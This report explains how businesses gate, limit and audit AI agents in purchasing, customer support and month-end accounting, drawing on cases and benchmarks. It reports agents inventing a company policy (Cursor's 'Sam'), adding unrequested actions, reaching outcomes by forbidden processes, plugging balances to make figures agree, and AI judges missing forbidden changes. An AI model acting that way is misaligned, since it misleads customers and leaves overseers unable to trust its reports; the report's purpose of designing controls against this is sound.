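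Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes a larger experiment in San Francisco. Andon Labs rented a shop for $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card. By September, $60,000 was left, according to an SFGate article quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Rent, wages and the cost of running the model may explain much of the fall, so it doesn't measure the cost of bad purchases.

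It is also unclear how much Luna can buy without approval. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post Luna generated 13 days after the shop opened, the agent claims to have approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards before any human saw them. The SFGate reporter writes that people still rubber-stamp every decision. Neither account gives a spending limit.

In Stockholm, some of Mona's mistakes affected other businesses. Willison (2026), a software developer, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona often sends suppliers several emails headed "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change a mistaken order. He argues that the people running such experiments should check outgoing actions that affect others. A purchasing department can do this by sending cancellations and changes through the same gate as new orders.

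In September 2026, Andon Labs opened its platform, Pion, to other organisations through a waiting list. Pion can give agents access to email, phones and banking. If a company connects its bank account and the bank requires a person to release each payment, the agent cannot complete a payment alone. It can still place orders by email, so the company needs a separate approval step for those.

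## How do the controls work in customer support?

A customer usually takes a support team's reply as the company's decision and acts on it, whereas a supplier that gets an odd order can ring the buyer to ask about it. Suppose a customer emails a shop to say her $240 coffee machine leaks and she wants her money back. Her email opens a ticket, the record a support team keeps of one customer's problem until someone solves it.

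### One ticket from start to finish

| Step | What the agent does | If the agent gets it wrong | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify | Labels the ticket "faulty product" | Someone changes the label | A log of the label, with later correction |
| 2. Set priority | Marks the ticket as routine | The customer waits longer | A separate check for emergencies |
| 3. Route | Puts the ticket in the returns team's queue | The team passes it on | A log, with later correction |
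| 4. Retrieve the account | Opens the customer's order | The agent may read or quote another person's data | Time-limited access to one customer's record |
| 5. Draft | Writes a reply that confirms the refund | Nothing happens yet | Staged draft |
| 6. Refund | Proposes $240 to the card that paid | The shop may never get the money back | A limit, above which a person approves |
| 7. Send | Submits the reply for sending | The customer acts on a false statement | Gated send |

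The message comes last, as in the pump order, so that the system can hold it back if the refund fails.

An agent can usually label and route tickets without approval because this changes only the shop's internal records. If a billing question goes to the returns team, someone there can pass it on in seconds. If approval were required, the agent would save very little work, since a person would have to read each ticket to check its label and could just as easily label it themselves. Staff corrections also give the shop a rough error rate without extra work, though it will be too low because nobody bothers to fix a wrong label that causes no trouble.

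### The urgent ticket in the routine queue

Suppose the customer adds, in the last line of her email, that the plug gets hot and smells of burning. The agent marks the ticket as routine because the rest of the email is about a refund, and the ticket joins a queue with a two-day wait. Anyone can correct the priority with one click, but that doesn't undo the delay, and by then she may have used the machine for two more days. The same problem arises if the agent marks a report of a stolen bank card as routine.

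The company can therefore be stricter about lowering a ticket's priority than about raising it. The agent can raise the priority by itself, since a false alarm takes up a minute of someone's time. Before a ticket joins the routine queue, separate software should check it for words that suggest danger, such as "smoke", "injured" or "stolen", and send anything doubtful to a person.

Checking a sample of the tickets an agent marked routine is a poor way to find urgent ones it missed. If ten of the day's 1,000 tickets are urgent and the agent marks one of them routine, a person who checks 50 of the 991 tickets marked routine has about a 5% chance of finding it.

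A ticket can also become urgent after the first message. *𝜏-knowledge* (2026), from Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, describes a support benchmark that includes customers who mention a medical emergency halfway through a conversation. The strongest models searched the support procedures again when they learned something new, while the weakest searched only once, at the start. The emergency check should run on every new message, so that it doesn't depend on how strong the company's model is.

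### Access to one customer's record

To answer the email about the coffee machine, the agent needs the record of one customer's order. The support system can request access to that record alone and tie that access to the ticket number. It should confirm the customer's identity through a signed-in account or a check such as a code sent to the phone on file. If it relied on the text of the email, anyone could claim to be the buyer and have the agent describe the order.

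The agent's access should last no longer than the ticket, but a ticket can stay open for weeks. If the customer takes nine days to return the machine, a nine-day token would be close to standing access. The system can instead issue fifteen-minute tokens and renew them only while the agent has work to do on the ticket. Renewal stops while the shop waits for the parcel and starts again when the parcel arrives or the customer writes. Once someone closes the ticket, the system issues no more tokens.

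The token doesn't control what the agent remembers. An agent that handles two tickets in one session could put the first customer's address into its reply to the second, even if it never held both tokens at once. Each ticket should therefore start with an empty workspace.

### Reviewing and sending the reply

The reviewer needs to see the customer's full message next to the draft, along with the order, the return record and the policy passage that the answer relies on. In the coffee machine example, the software can highlight the $240 in the draft and show the amount the customer paid beside it.

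Shortening this evidence can make a gate reject legitimate work. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated airline and shop conversations, using two GPT-4.1 models as agents. In most of them, a second model checked each proposed change to a customer's record against a digest of recent messages, each cut to 800 characters. In one conversation, the order's status appeared at character 950 and was cut off. The checker couldn't confirm that the order was still pending, so it rejected a legitimate change five times, and the system ended the conversation. In another, the digest left out the part where the customer proved their identity.

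Across the whole experiment, the gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. Im traced the fault in only two conversations, so it may explain little of that result. The checker was a model, but a person given a shortened record would lack the same facts.

When a reviewer edits a draft, the software should save both versions and the reviewer's name, as in the guarded-commit design. It also helps to ask for a reason, such as "wrong fact", "wrong policy" or "tone". Without reasons, style edits such as changing "Hi" to "Dear" make the agent look unreliable, and a corrected refund amount is hard to find among them.

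If no reviewer answers, the reply should stay unsent. A system that sends it anyway after four hours delays the reply but doesn't require approval. Instead, the system can remind the reviewer after an hour, pass the draft to a colleague after four, and meanwhile send the customer a prewritten acknowledgement that contains no promises. If the customer writes again, the agent should prepare a new draft because the old one is out of date.

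Some standard replies, such as a tracking link or password-reset instructions, can go out unreviewed if the company has approved the wording in advance, software fills in the blanks from the customer's record, and the reply doesn't grant an exception. The agent then only chooses which reply to send. It can still choose badly, for example by sending a tracking link to a customer who reports a burning smell, so a ticket that triggers the emergency check should always go to a person.

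### Four hundred replies

Suppose the agent drafts 400 replies in a day and 4% of them, or 16, are wrong. In the approval-screen study, reviewers with the best screen stopped about three quarters of the errors. At that rate, a reviewer would catch 12 of the 16, and four would reach customers. Reviewing all 400 drafts at the study's pace of 33 seconds per decision would take 3.7 hours.

The table compares this with cheaper arrangements. The third row is based on the assumption that 100 of the replies mention money or company policy and that these contain 12 of the 16 errors. A company would have to check this assumption against its own tickets.

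| What the reviewer reads | Drafts read | Errors stopped | Errors sent | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 16 | None |
| One reply in ten, at random | 40 | 1.2 on average | 14.8 on average | 22 minutes |
| Every reply about money or policy | 100 | 9 | 7 | 55 minutes |
| Every reply | 400 | 12 | 4 | 3.7 hours |

Checking a random one in ten replies is an unreliable way to detect errors within a single day. There is an 18% chance that the 40 sampled replies include none of the 16 errors. The reviewer also misses a quarter of the errors they read, which raises the chance of a day with no findings to about 28%. The manager needs several weeks of samples to estimate the error rate, and by then most of the wrong replies from those weeks will have reached customers.

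### How much the agent may refund

Limits on refunds work much like the limits on purchase orders. These amounts are illustrative:

| Refund | Who approves it |
|---|---|
| Up to $50, if the records confirm a return or a lost parcel | Nobody: the payment service pays automatically |
| Any other refund up to $500 | A support worker |
| Above $500 | The support lead |

Refunding the coffee machine requires a support worker's approval. The payment service should hold the credential for refunds and calculate the maximum refund, which is the price paid minus any earlier refunds on the order. If the customer paid $240 and the shop has already refunded $60 for late delivery, the limit is $180, even if the agent proposes $240. The service should send the money only to the card or account that paid for the order.

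Refunds small enough to skip approval can still add up, as the twelve $900 orders did. If the agent starts treating late parcels as lost, and the courier's record doesn't distinguish the two, it could make 300 refunds of $45 in a day, or $13,500. With a daily cap of $2,000 on automatic refunds, the service would pay the first 44 and send the rest to a person. Discount codes, store credit and free replacements should also count towards the cap, since the agents in Project Vend gave away a lot in these forms.

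A wrong refusal is easier to correct, because the shop can still pay later. But the customer may give up, and then nobody at the shop learns of the mistake. A refusal should therefore go through the gated send too, even though no money moves.

### Two answers that misled customers

In April 2025, the coding tool Cursor began logging some users out when they switched between devices. According to Fortune, users who contacted support got an email from "Sam" saying this was expected behaviour under a new login policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing "one device per subscription as a core security feature". Cursor had no such policy, and Sam was an AI system with no person behind it.

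Users shared the answer on Reddit, and several said they were cancelling their subscriptions. dev.ua reports that the company corrected the answer there three hours later and that its co-founder Michael Truell apologised.

A gated send would have required a person to review the email before it reached the customer, but the invented policy was plausible and confidently worded, so a hurried reviewer might have approved it. A screen that showed the source of each policy statement would have made the mistake much easier to catch, because the invented policy had no source.

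The other case concerns who pays when a chatbot gives wrong information. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked for a flight on Air Canada's website after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked a flight the same day. Air Canada later refused the refund, and another page of its website said that passengers could not apply after travelling.

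Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had said, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the other page, which the chatbot had linked to. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or a fixed page, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

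Business Law Today notes that the tribunal's ruling is not a court decision, so its legal weight is limited. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the error may not have come from a language model, though the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to one.

Approval before each message suits email better than live chat, where a customer expects an answer within seconds. For chat, a company can restrict answers about refunds and other policies to approved text, and pass anything else to a person.

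### Suggested replies and human support staff

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a different arrangement, in which people ran the conversation and could use or ignore an AI tool's suggestions. It followed 5,172 support workers at a large business-software company, most of them in the Philippines. The tool read each chat as it happened and suggested replies and technical documents.

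The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare how results changed for workers who got it and for colleagues who didn't have it yet. They had records of about 3 million chats, including 1.2 million by the 1,636 workers who got the tool. Managers decided who went first, so the order wasn't random. A pilot with about 50 workers assigned the tool at random, and its results were in the same direction, but the researchers couldn't identify its control group.

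With the tool, workers resolved 15% more problems per hour, up 0.30 from an average of 1.97. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and customers became less likely to ask for a manager. The share of problems resolved stayed close to 82%, and customer satisfaction hardly changed.

The gains varied widely with skill and experience. The least skilled fifth of workers resolved 36% more problems per hour, while the most skilled fifth didn't improve. Workers in their first month resolved about 0.7 more problems per hour, and those with more than a year's experience saw no gain. Workers with two months' experience who used the tool did as well as workers with more than six months' experience who didn't.

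These results measure assistance, which differs from reviewing an autonomous agent's work. The support worker had talked to the customer and was going to write an answer anyway, whereas a reviewer gets a finished draft about a case they may know nothing about. Workers followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, but they may have ignored the others for many reasons, and the main results don't include how many bad suggestions they caught. The tool also made no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation. A company therefore can't assume that approving an agent's drafts will bring the same 15% gain.

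The most skilled workers' resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool distracted them or tempted them to take the quicker option. The same may happen when people review an AI agent's work. In a survey in *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, about 77% of respondents said that AI suggestions made their service faster, but only 64% agreed that the suggestions were good.

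### How well agents handle support tasks

Leading models now complete more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecoms tasks in the τ-bench family, according to Sierra, which maintains the benchmark. They do much worse when they have to find the company's rules themselves. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests this with banking tasks built around roughly 700 internal documents. The average task requires information from about 19 documents and nine or ten tool calls.

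| | Passed on the first try | Passed on all four tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, at the launch in March 2026 | 25.5% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5, a few months later | 37.4% | 20.6% |

Newer models have come out since, so the best current score is probably higher. The tasks are deliberately hard, and most support teams get many tickets that need only one document. But search wasn't the only difficulty, because the best result at launch was only about 40% even when the researchers gave the agents the right documents. The last column shows that an agent that handles a type of ticket correctly once may fail on the next attempt, so a company should repeat its tests before removing a gate.

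Many models also did what the task required but added an action nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute while replacing a card. If the dispute is held as a separate draft, a reviewer can reject it and still approve the new card.

These scores depend mainly on the final state of the records. As the tests with withdrawn approvals showed, an agent can reach the right state in a forbidden way. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 120 tasks from regulated services such as banking, insurance and healthcare. In one task, a customer reports an error by phone and the bank needs written confirmation. US rules then require the bank to tell the customer that confirmation is needed and where to send it. An agent can file the dispute correctly without giving the customer this information.

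In 840 runs across seven models, the agent reached the right outcome 69.3% of the time, but it both reached the right outcome and followed the required process only 13.8% of the time. A language model made many of the judgements about process. It agreed with a human expert on 88% of 120 runs, but the researchers had also used those runs to develop it. The 13.8% figure is therefore uncertain, though the gap between the two rates is large.

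In the standard version of CXBench, the agent prepares a draft, the customer confirms the details, and software submits the draft if the confirmed details match it. When GPT-5.4 could submit directly, the share of runs that passed both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, but some of the checks penalised direct submission itself. Without those checks, the share was 18.3%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Controlled submission guarantees that the customer has confirmed the details, but it doesn't make the agent give legally required notices.

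A company also has to notice failures in real tickets, which have no correct answer to check against. Many companies ask another model to judge the conversation. In Im's simulations, agents without gates made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. Human reviewers confirmed 11 such changes in a sample, and the standard AI judge passed all 11 conversations. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of them. When it also received the company's policy, it flagged all 11, but it also flagged 40 of the 55 conversations that the reviewers considered fully correct.

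A simple program also caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred, and it failed only two of the 55 correct conversations. It was almost certain to catch the 11, because they counted as forbidden partly because the task called for no change. It also can't detect a change with the wrong details, such as a refund for the wrong order. But a shop can run this check cheaply on its own tickets if it first writes down which types of request allow a refund, a cancellation or a new address.

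## How do the controls work in a monthly financial close?

The monthly close turns a month of invoices, payments and payroll into finished accounts, usually in the first days of the following month. An accounts department can review the whole month's work before anyone relies on it, whereas a support team's wrong reply can reach the customer within minutes. Most mistakes are easy to fix until the company reports its figures, so the most important commit points come late, when someone posts an entry to the ledger and when someone locks the month.

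### From the first invoice to the locked month

The table follows the close of September's accounts. The controller is the manager who runs the accounting department.

| Step | What the agent prepares | What a person commits |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect transactions | A list of September's invoices, payments and payroll, with gaps marked | Nothing yet |
| 2. Reconcile accounts | A comparison of two records, such as the ledger and the bank statement, with a reason for each difference | A clerk accepts or rejects the reasons |
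| 3. Propose adjusting entries | Journal entries for costs and income that the ledger doesn't yet show | Nothing yet |
| 4. Explain variances | A comparison with the budget and with August | Budget holders confirm the explanations |
| 5. Assemble the package | Draft accounts with the reconciliations and evidence attached | Nothing yet |
| 6. Review | Answers to the controller's questions | The controller approves or rejects each entry |
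| 7. Post | Nothing | Someone other than the preparer posts the approved entries, which changes the ledger |
| 8. Lock | A list of unfinished items | The controller locks September, and the ledger accepts no more entries for it |

The draft accounts in step 5 include every entry as if the controller had approved it. If the controller rejects a $48,000 expense, the profit in the package is $48,000 too low, so the software should rebuild the package after posting.

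Software companies already offer agents for much of this preparation. *The Dawn of Touchless Finance Operations* (Causey, 2025) describes an Oracle agent that reconciles account balances and drafts journal entries for review and approval. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists separate agents for accruals, fixed assets, account reviews and invoices between companies in the same group.

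### A $48,000 accrual

Suppose a consultancy worked 320 hours for the company in September at $150 an hour and will send its invoice in October. On 30 September the company owes $48,000 but has no invoice to record. An accrual is an entry that records the cost in the month the company received the service. Without it, September's profit would be $48,000 too high and October's $48,000 too low.

Every journal entry has debits and credits, which must add up to the same amount. Here the debit increases consulting expenses and the credit increases accrued liabilities, the account for amounts owed but not yet invoiced. The agent saves both lines as a parked entry, the accounting equivalent of a staged draft, which doesn't change any account balance until someone posts it.

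| Part of the parked entry | Content | What the reviewer checks |
|---|---|---|
| Debit | Consulting expenses, $48,000 | The account and department are right |
| Credit | Accrued liabilities, $48,000 | Nobody has already recorded this debt |
| Calculation | 320 hours × $150 | The hours match the timesheets and the rate matches the contract |
| Period | September | The consultancy did the work between 1 and 30 September |
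| Evidence | Contract, timesheets and a message from the project manager | The project manager confirms that the company received the work |
| Invoice search | No invoice found by 3 October | A new search just before posting still finds none |
| Reversal | 1 October | The date falls in the next month |
| Preparer | Close agent, at a clerk's request | The reviewer is neither the clerk nor the agent |

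Software can do the multiplication, compare the dates and repeat the invoice search. The project manager's message matters because software can't determine from a timesheet whether the consultancy did the work properly.

The controller can post the entry from a personal login, which is a human-commit step, or the ledger software can post it once the controller's approval is on record. In either case, the clerk who asked for the entry shouldn't approve it. If the clerk corrects the hours to 300, the clerk has also helped prepare the entry, and the controller has to approve the new amount of $45,000.

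The accrual is temporary because the company will record the same cost again when it books the invoice. A reversing entry on 1 October prevents double counting.

| Date | Entry | September expense | October expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | Accrual | +$48,000 | |
| 1 October | Reversal | | −$48,000 |
| 14 October | Consultancy's invoice | | +$48,000 |
| Total | | $48,000 | $0 |

If the invoice is $49,200, the company records the extra $1,200 in October. If nobody reverses the accrual, the company records $96,000 of expenses for $48,000 of work. Accounting systems can post reversals automatically, so the controller should approve the reversal together with the accrual.

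### An entry that only makes the accounts balance

Suppose the ledger shows $312,400 in the bank on 30 September and the bank statement shows $309,150. The agent can't explain the $3,250 difference, so it proposes debiting miscellaneous expenses and crediting cash by that amount. Accountants call this entry a plug. It passes every arithmetic check because its debits equal its credits and, once someone posts it, the ledger agrees with the bank.

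But the difference came from a customer's cheque that the company deposited on 30 September and the bank credited on 1 October. The company had no such expense. The plug makes September's profit $3,250 too low, and when the cheque clears, the bank balance will be $3,250 higher than the ledger balance. A contract and timesheets supported the accrual, but the only reason for the plug is to remove the difference.

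Accounting software should therefore require each entry to cite a document from outside the ledger, and the reviewer should open that document, because models often cite the wrong one. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of invented invoices, contracts and bank statements, and asked them to write journal entries, produce a balance sheet and report any contradiction between the documents. No model got more than 46% of the balance sheets exactly right.

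In a smaller set of tests with one of the models, Gemini 3 Flash, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amounts cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points, while giving the model only the relevant documents reduced it by 26.4 points. A company could try something similar by letting the agent search only the consultancy's documents when it prepares the consultancy's accrual.

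Tumpati and colleagues also tested what happens when software points out an imbalance. A program compared each model's balance sheet with the one implied by its entries, showed the model where the two differed, and allowed one revision. For three models, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the models got worse at reporting contradictory documents. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate fell by 52 points, Qwen 3 235B's by 17, and Gemini's by 13, though Gemini's fall could be due to chance.

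The feedback seems to have led the models to make the figures agree when they should have questioned the documents. Stronger models might resist this better, and real documents are messier than these. Still, it makes sense to have the agent look for contradictions before it sees any balance differences, and to let it leave a difference unexplained.

### The entry nobody proposed

Some accruals are missed entirely. COSO is a joint initiative of five accounting, finance and auditing associations, and US companies widely use its framework for internal control. Its paper *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) gives an example called "The Vanishing Accrual", in which an AI process accrues expenses based on past invoices. When a supplier switches from monthly to quarterly billing, the process fails to record the monthly accrual. The accountants notice during the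 variance analysis, which lengthens the close and contributes to an adjustment the following month.

An approval gate can't catch a missing accrual, because there is no draft to reject. The company needs a separate list of what it expects to see, such as its active contracts. Software could compare each contract with the month's invoices and accruals, and show the controller any that has neither. The team in COSO's example adds alerts for changed billing patterns, a controller's review of the accrual logic at each close, and limits above which a person must investigate a variance. If a limit is set too high, say at $50,000, a missing $48,000 accrual can go unnoticed.

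### Access that ends with the period

The agent's access can follow the same calendar as the close. On 1 October the controller gives the agent permission to read September's ledger and supporting documents and to park entries. It cannot post or approve entries or change the lock. As with a support ticket, the authorization server renews the agent's short-lived tokens only while September is open.

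When the controller locks September on 7 October, the ledger must reject further entries for that month so that a colleague can't post a late one that nobody reviewed. The server must also stop renewing the agent's tokens, or the agent will still be able to read September's payroll.

Someone should post or delete every parked entry before the lock. Otherwise a draft that the controller never approved could still be there if September reopens. The accrual's reversal isn't affected, because it belongs to October.

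Suppose the company discovers on 20 October that it left out a $15,000 invoice for September. If the amount is small for the company and it hasn't yet reported the month, the controller may record the invoice in October. If the controller reopens September instead, the agent's old permission should stay expired. The agent needs a new permission that names the invoice and the accounts involved, and that ends when September locks again. The person who wants the extra entry shouldn't be able to reopen the month alone, and the software should rebuild the package afterwards because September's profit has changed.

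### How well models close the books

AccountingBench, a 2025 test by the research company Penrose, had models close the books of a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue, month by month, using a year of its financial data. Penrose compared the results with a certified public accountant's work. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Errors accumulated in later months, and overall balances ended up more than 15% off, or about half a million dollars.

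Models sometimes recorded transactions before they had correctly interpreted the source data, then struggled to correct them. Once the accounts contained errors, the models' reasoning became confused and they stopped trying to fix the errors, which led to more. Each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances, so a mistake in January carries into February. A careful human review before each lock should slow the build-up of errors, though the test didn't measure that.

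These models are now old. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tests newer ones on 160 tasks set in ten invented companies, each frozen at a month-end close. Forty-two accounting experts wrote the tasks and about 14 marking criteria for each. An average task requires information from seven or eight files. The table shows the average share of criteria that the three best models met.

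| Type of task | Claude Fable 5 | Muse Spark 1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconciliation | 59.4% | 52.8% | 55.3% |
| Data entry | 58.6% | 57.9% | 52.4% |
| Variance analysis | 56.8% | 57.2% | 50.2% |
| Schedules and accruals | 51.0% | 46.4% | 46.5% |
| All tasks | 56.4% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

Each model tried every task eight times. The best model got 21.5% of the tasks completely right at least once, and no model got more than 2.6% right on all eight attempts. For 58% of the tasks, no model ever produced a fully correct solution.

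One of the public practice tasks shows that two records can agree and both be wrong. Muse Spark 1.1 had to check costs that a law firm had paid on behalf of clients and expected to recover. Both records of these costs showed $0.00, so the model concluded that they agreed. But the firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 of lawyers' fees as ordinary expenses, which left them out of both records. The model had found the bills but hadn't opened the document that made the fees recoverable.

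More often, the best models had the documents they needed but drew the wrong conclusion from them. For each of the three models, reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of the failures that Benchek and colleagues classified. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A reviewer who checked only the amount would have approved the release. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* adds that a model may find a discrepancy early, then leave it out of its final entry or contradict it.

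The scores probably understate how well agents handle an ordinary close. The test uses companies chosen because three earlier models had done their tasks badly, and stronger models have come out since. The researchers also excluded tasks that require asking a person a question. Mercor built the test with Ramp, a finance software company with its own accounting agent, so both have a commercial interest in the field. Each task is set at a single month-end, so the results don't show whether newer models still let errors grow from month to month.

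People who work with AI tools seem to do much better than models working alone. Public Accountant describes a study by Stanford and MIT researchers in which accountants with AI-enabled bookkeeping software finished the month-end close 7.5 days sooner on average, without a loss of quality. Like the support workers' 15% gain, this result is for people assisted by AI and may not hold for people who mainly approve an agent's drafts.

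### Four authorised steps and one unprofitable sale

Even if every entry is correct and has evidence, the transactions can fail to make business sense together. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) illustrates this with a scenario from the consulting firm PwC. When a sale closes in one system, an agent in a second system posts the revenue. Other agents buy outside services to fulfil the contract and raise the salesperson's commission. Each agent has permission for its own step, and no single system contains a conflict.

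In the scenario, nobody notices a problem for nine months. Then a manual analysis of profit margins reveals 87 sales on which the commission was larger than the profit left after paying for outside services. For example, a $100,000 sale might require $90,000 of outside services and a $12,000 commission, for a loss of $2,000.

The monthly close is a good time to look for sales that lose money, provided that all the systems use the same contract number. The agent can add up the revenue, outside costs and commission for each contract, and the controller can review those that made a loss. If an outside firm has done its work but not yet sent an invoice, an accrual records the cost in the same month as the revenue. The company could also hold back the commission until someone has confirmed the costs.

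### What US rules require of public companies

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 makes the managers of US public companies responsible for controls over their accounts, and they remain responsible when an agent prepares the entries. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify each quarterly and annual report and declare, among other things, that they are responsible for the company's internal controls and have evaluated them. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's internal control over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies the external auditor must also give an opinion on it.

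The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of these companies. Its staff warned auditors in 2013 that a signature by itself provides little or no evidence that a review worked. The auditor also has to find out what the reviewer compared, which differences were large enough to investigate, and how the reviewer resolved them.

The review also has to be precise enough to catch errors that would matter to investors. Suppose an error of $500,000 would matter, and the controller examines only accruals above $50,000. As with the twelve $900 orders, twelve wrong accruals of $48,000 would each fall below the threshold but add up to $576,000, so the controller should also check the total of the smaller accruals. The company should keep any questions to the project manager and the answers, in addition to the record of what the controller saw, which a guarded commit would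 already save.

COSO bases the amount of evidence a company needs on whether management relies on the AI. Suppose an AI system matches journal entries to supporting documents. If the controller approves the entries from the system's output alone, management is relying on it, and the company has to document the prompt, the settings and the model version, explain how it chose any samples, and record how it dealt with exceptions. If a person repeats the matching for all or some of the entries and documents the result, the company may need less evidence about the AI system.

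COSO does accept some automatic posting. In one of its examples, a reconciliation agent posts a match without human approval if its confidence exceeds a tested threshold and the match breaks no policy. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and someone later checks a sample of the posted matches. Automatic posting suits a bank payment with a matching invoice better than the $48,000 accrual, because a high confidence score doesn't show that the consultancy did the work. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) dates the guidance to 23 February 2026.

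Regulators have begun to discuss AI in financial reporting, mostly in general terms. At a December conference, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US public companies, stressed the need for AI governance, according to the Center for Audit Quality, or CAQ (2025). Speakers also reminded auditors to document how a model works and to maintain human oversight of AI-driven controls. CAQ (2026) warned in August that "invisible AI" inside everyday accounting software can influence a company's reports without the company knowing. Recording whether a person or an agent prepared each entry would make such influence easier to notice.

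PCAOB board member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that the board had fallen behind on AI and that audit firms needed clear guidance, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025). That year, PCAOB staff spoke with more than 250 chairs of audit committees, the directors who oversee a company's audit. The topics included the possible effects of AI, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that the board later received dozens of public comment letters asking it to make AI a top priority. A company that plans to use an agent in its close should first ask its auditor what evidence the agent's entries will need, because it may not be able to recreate missing records at year-end.
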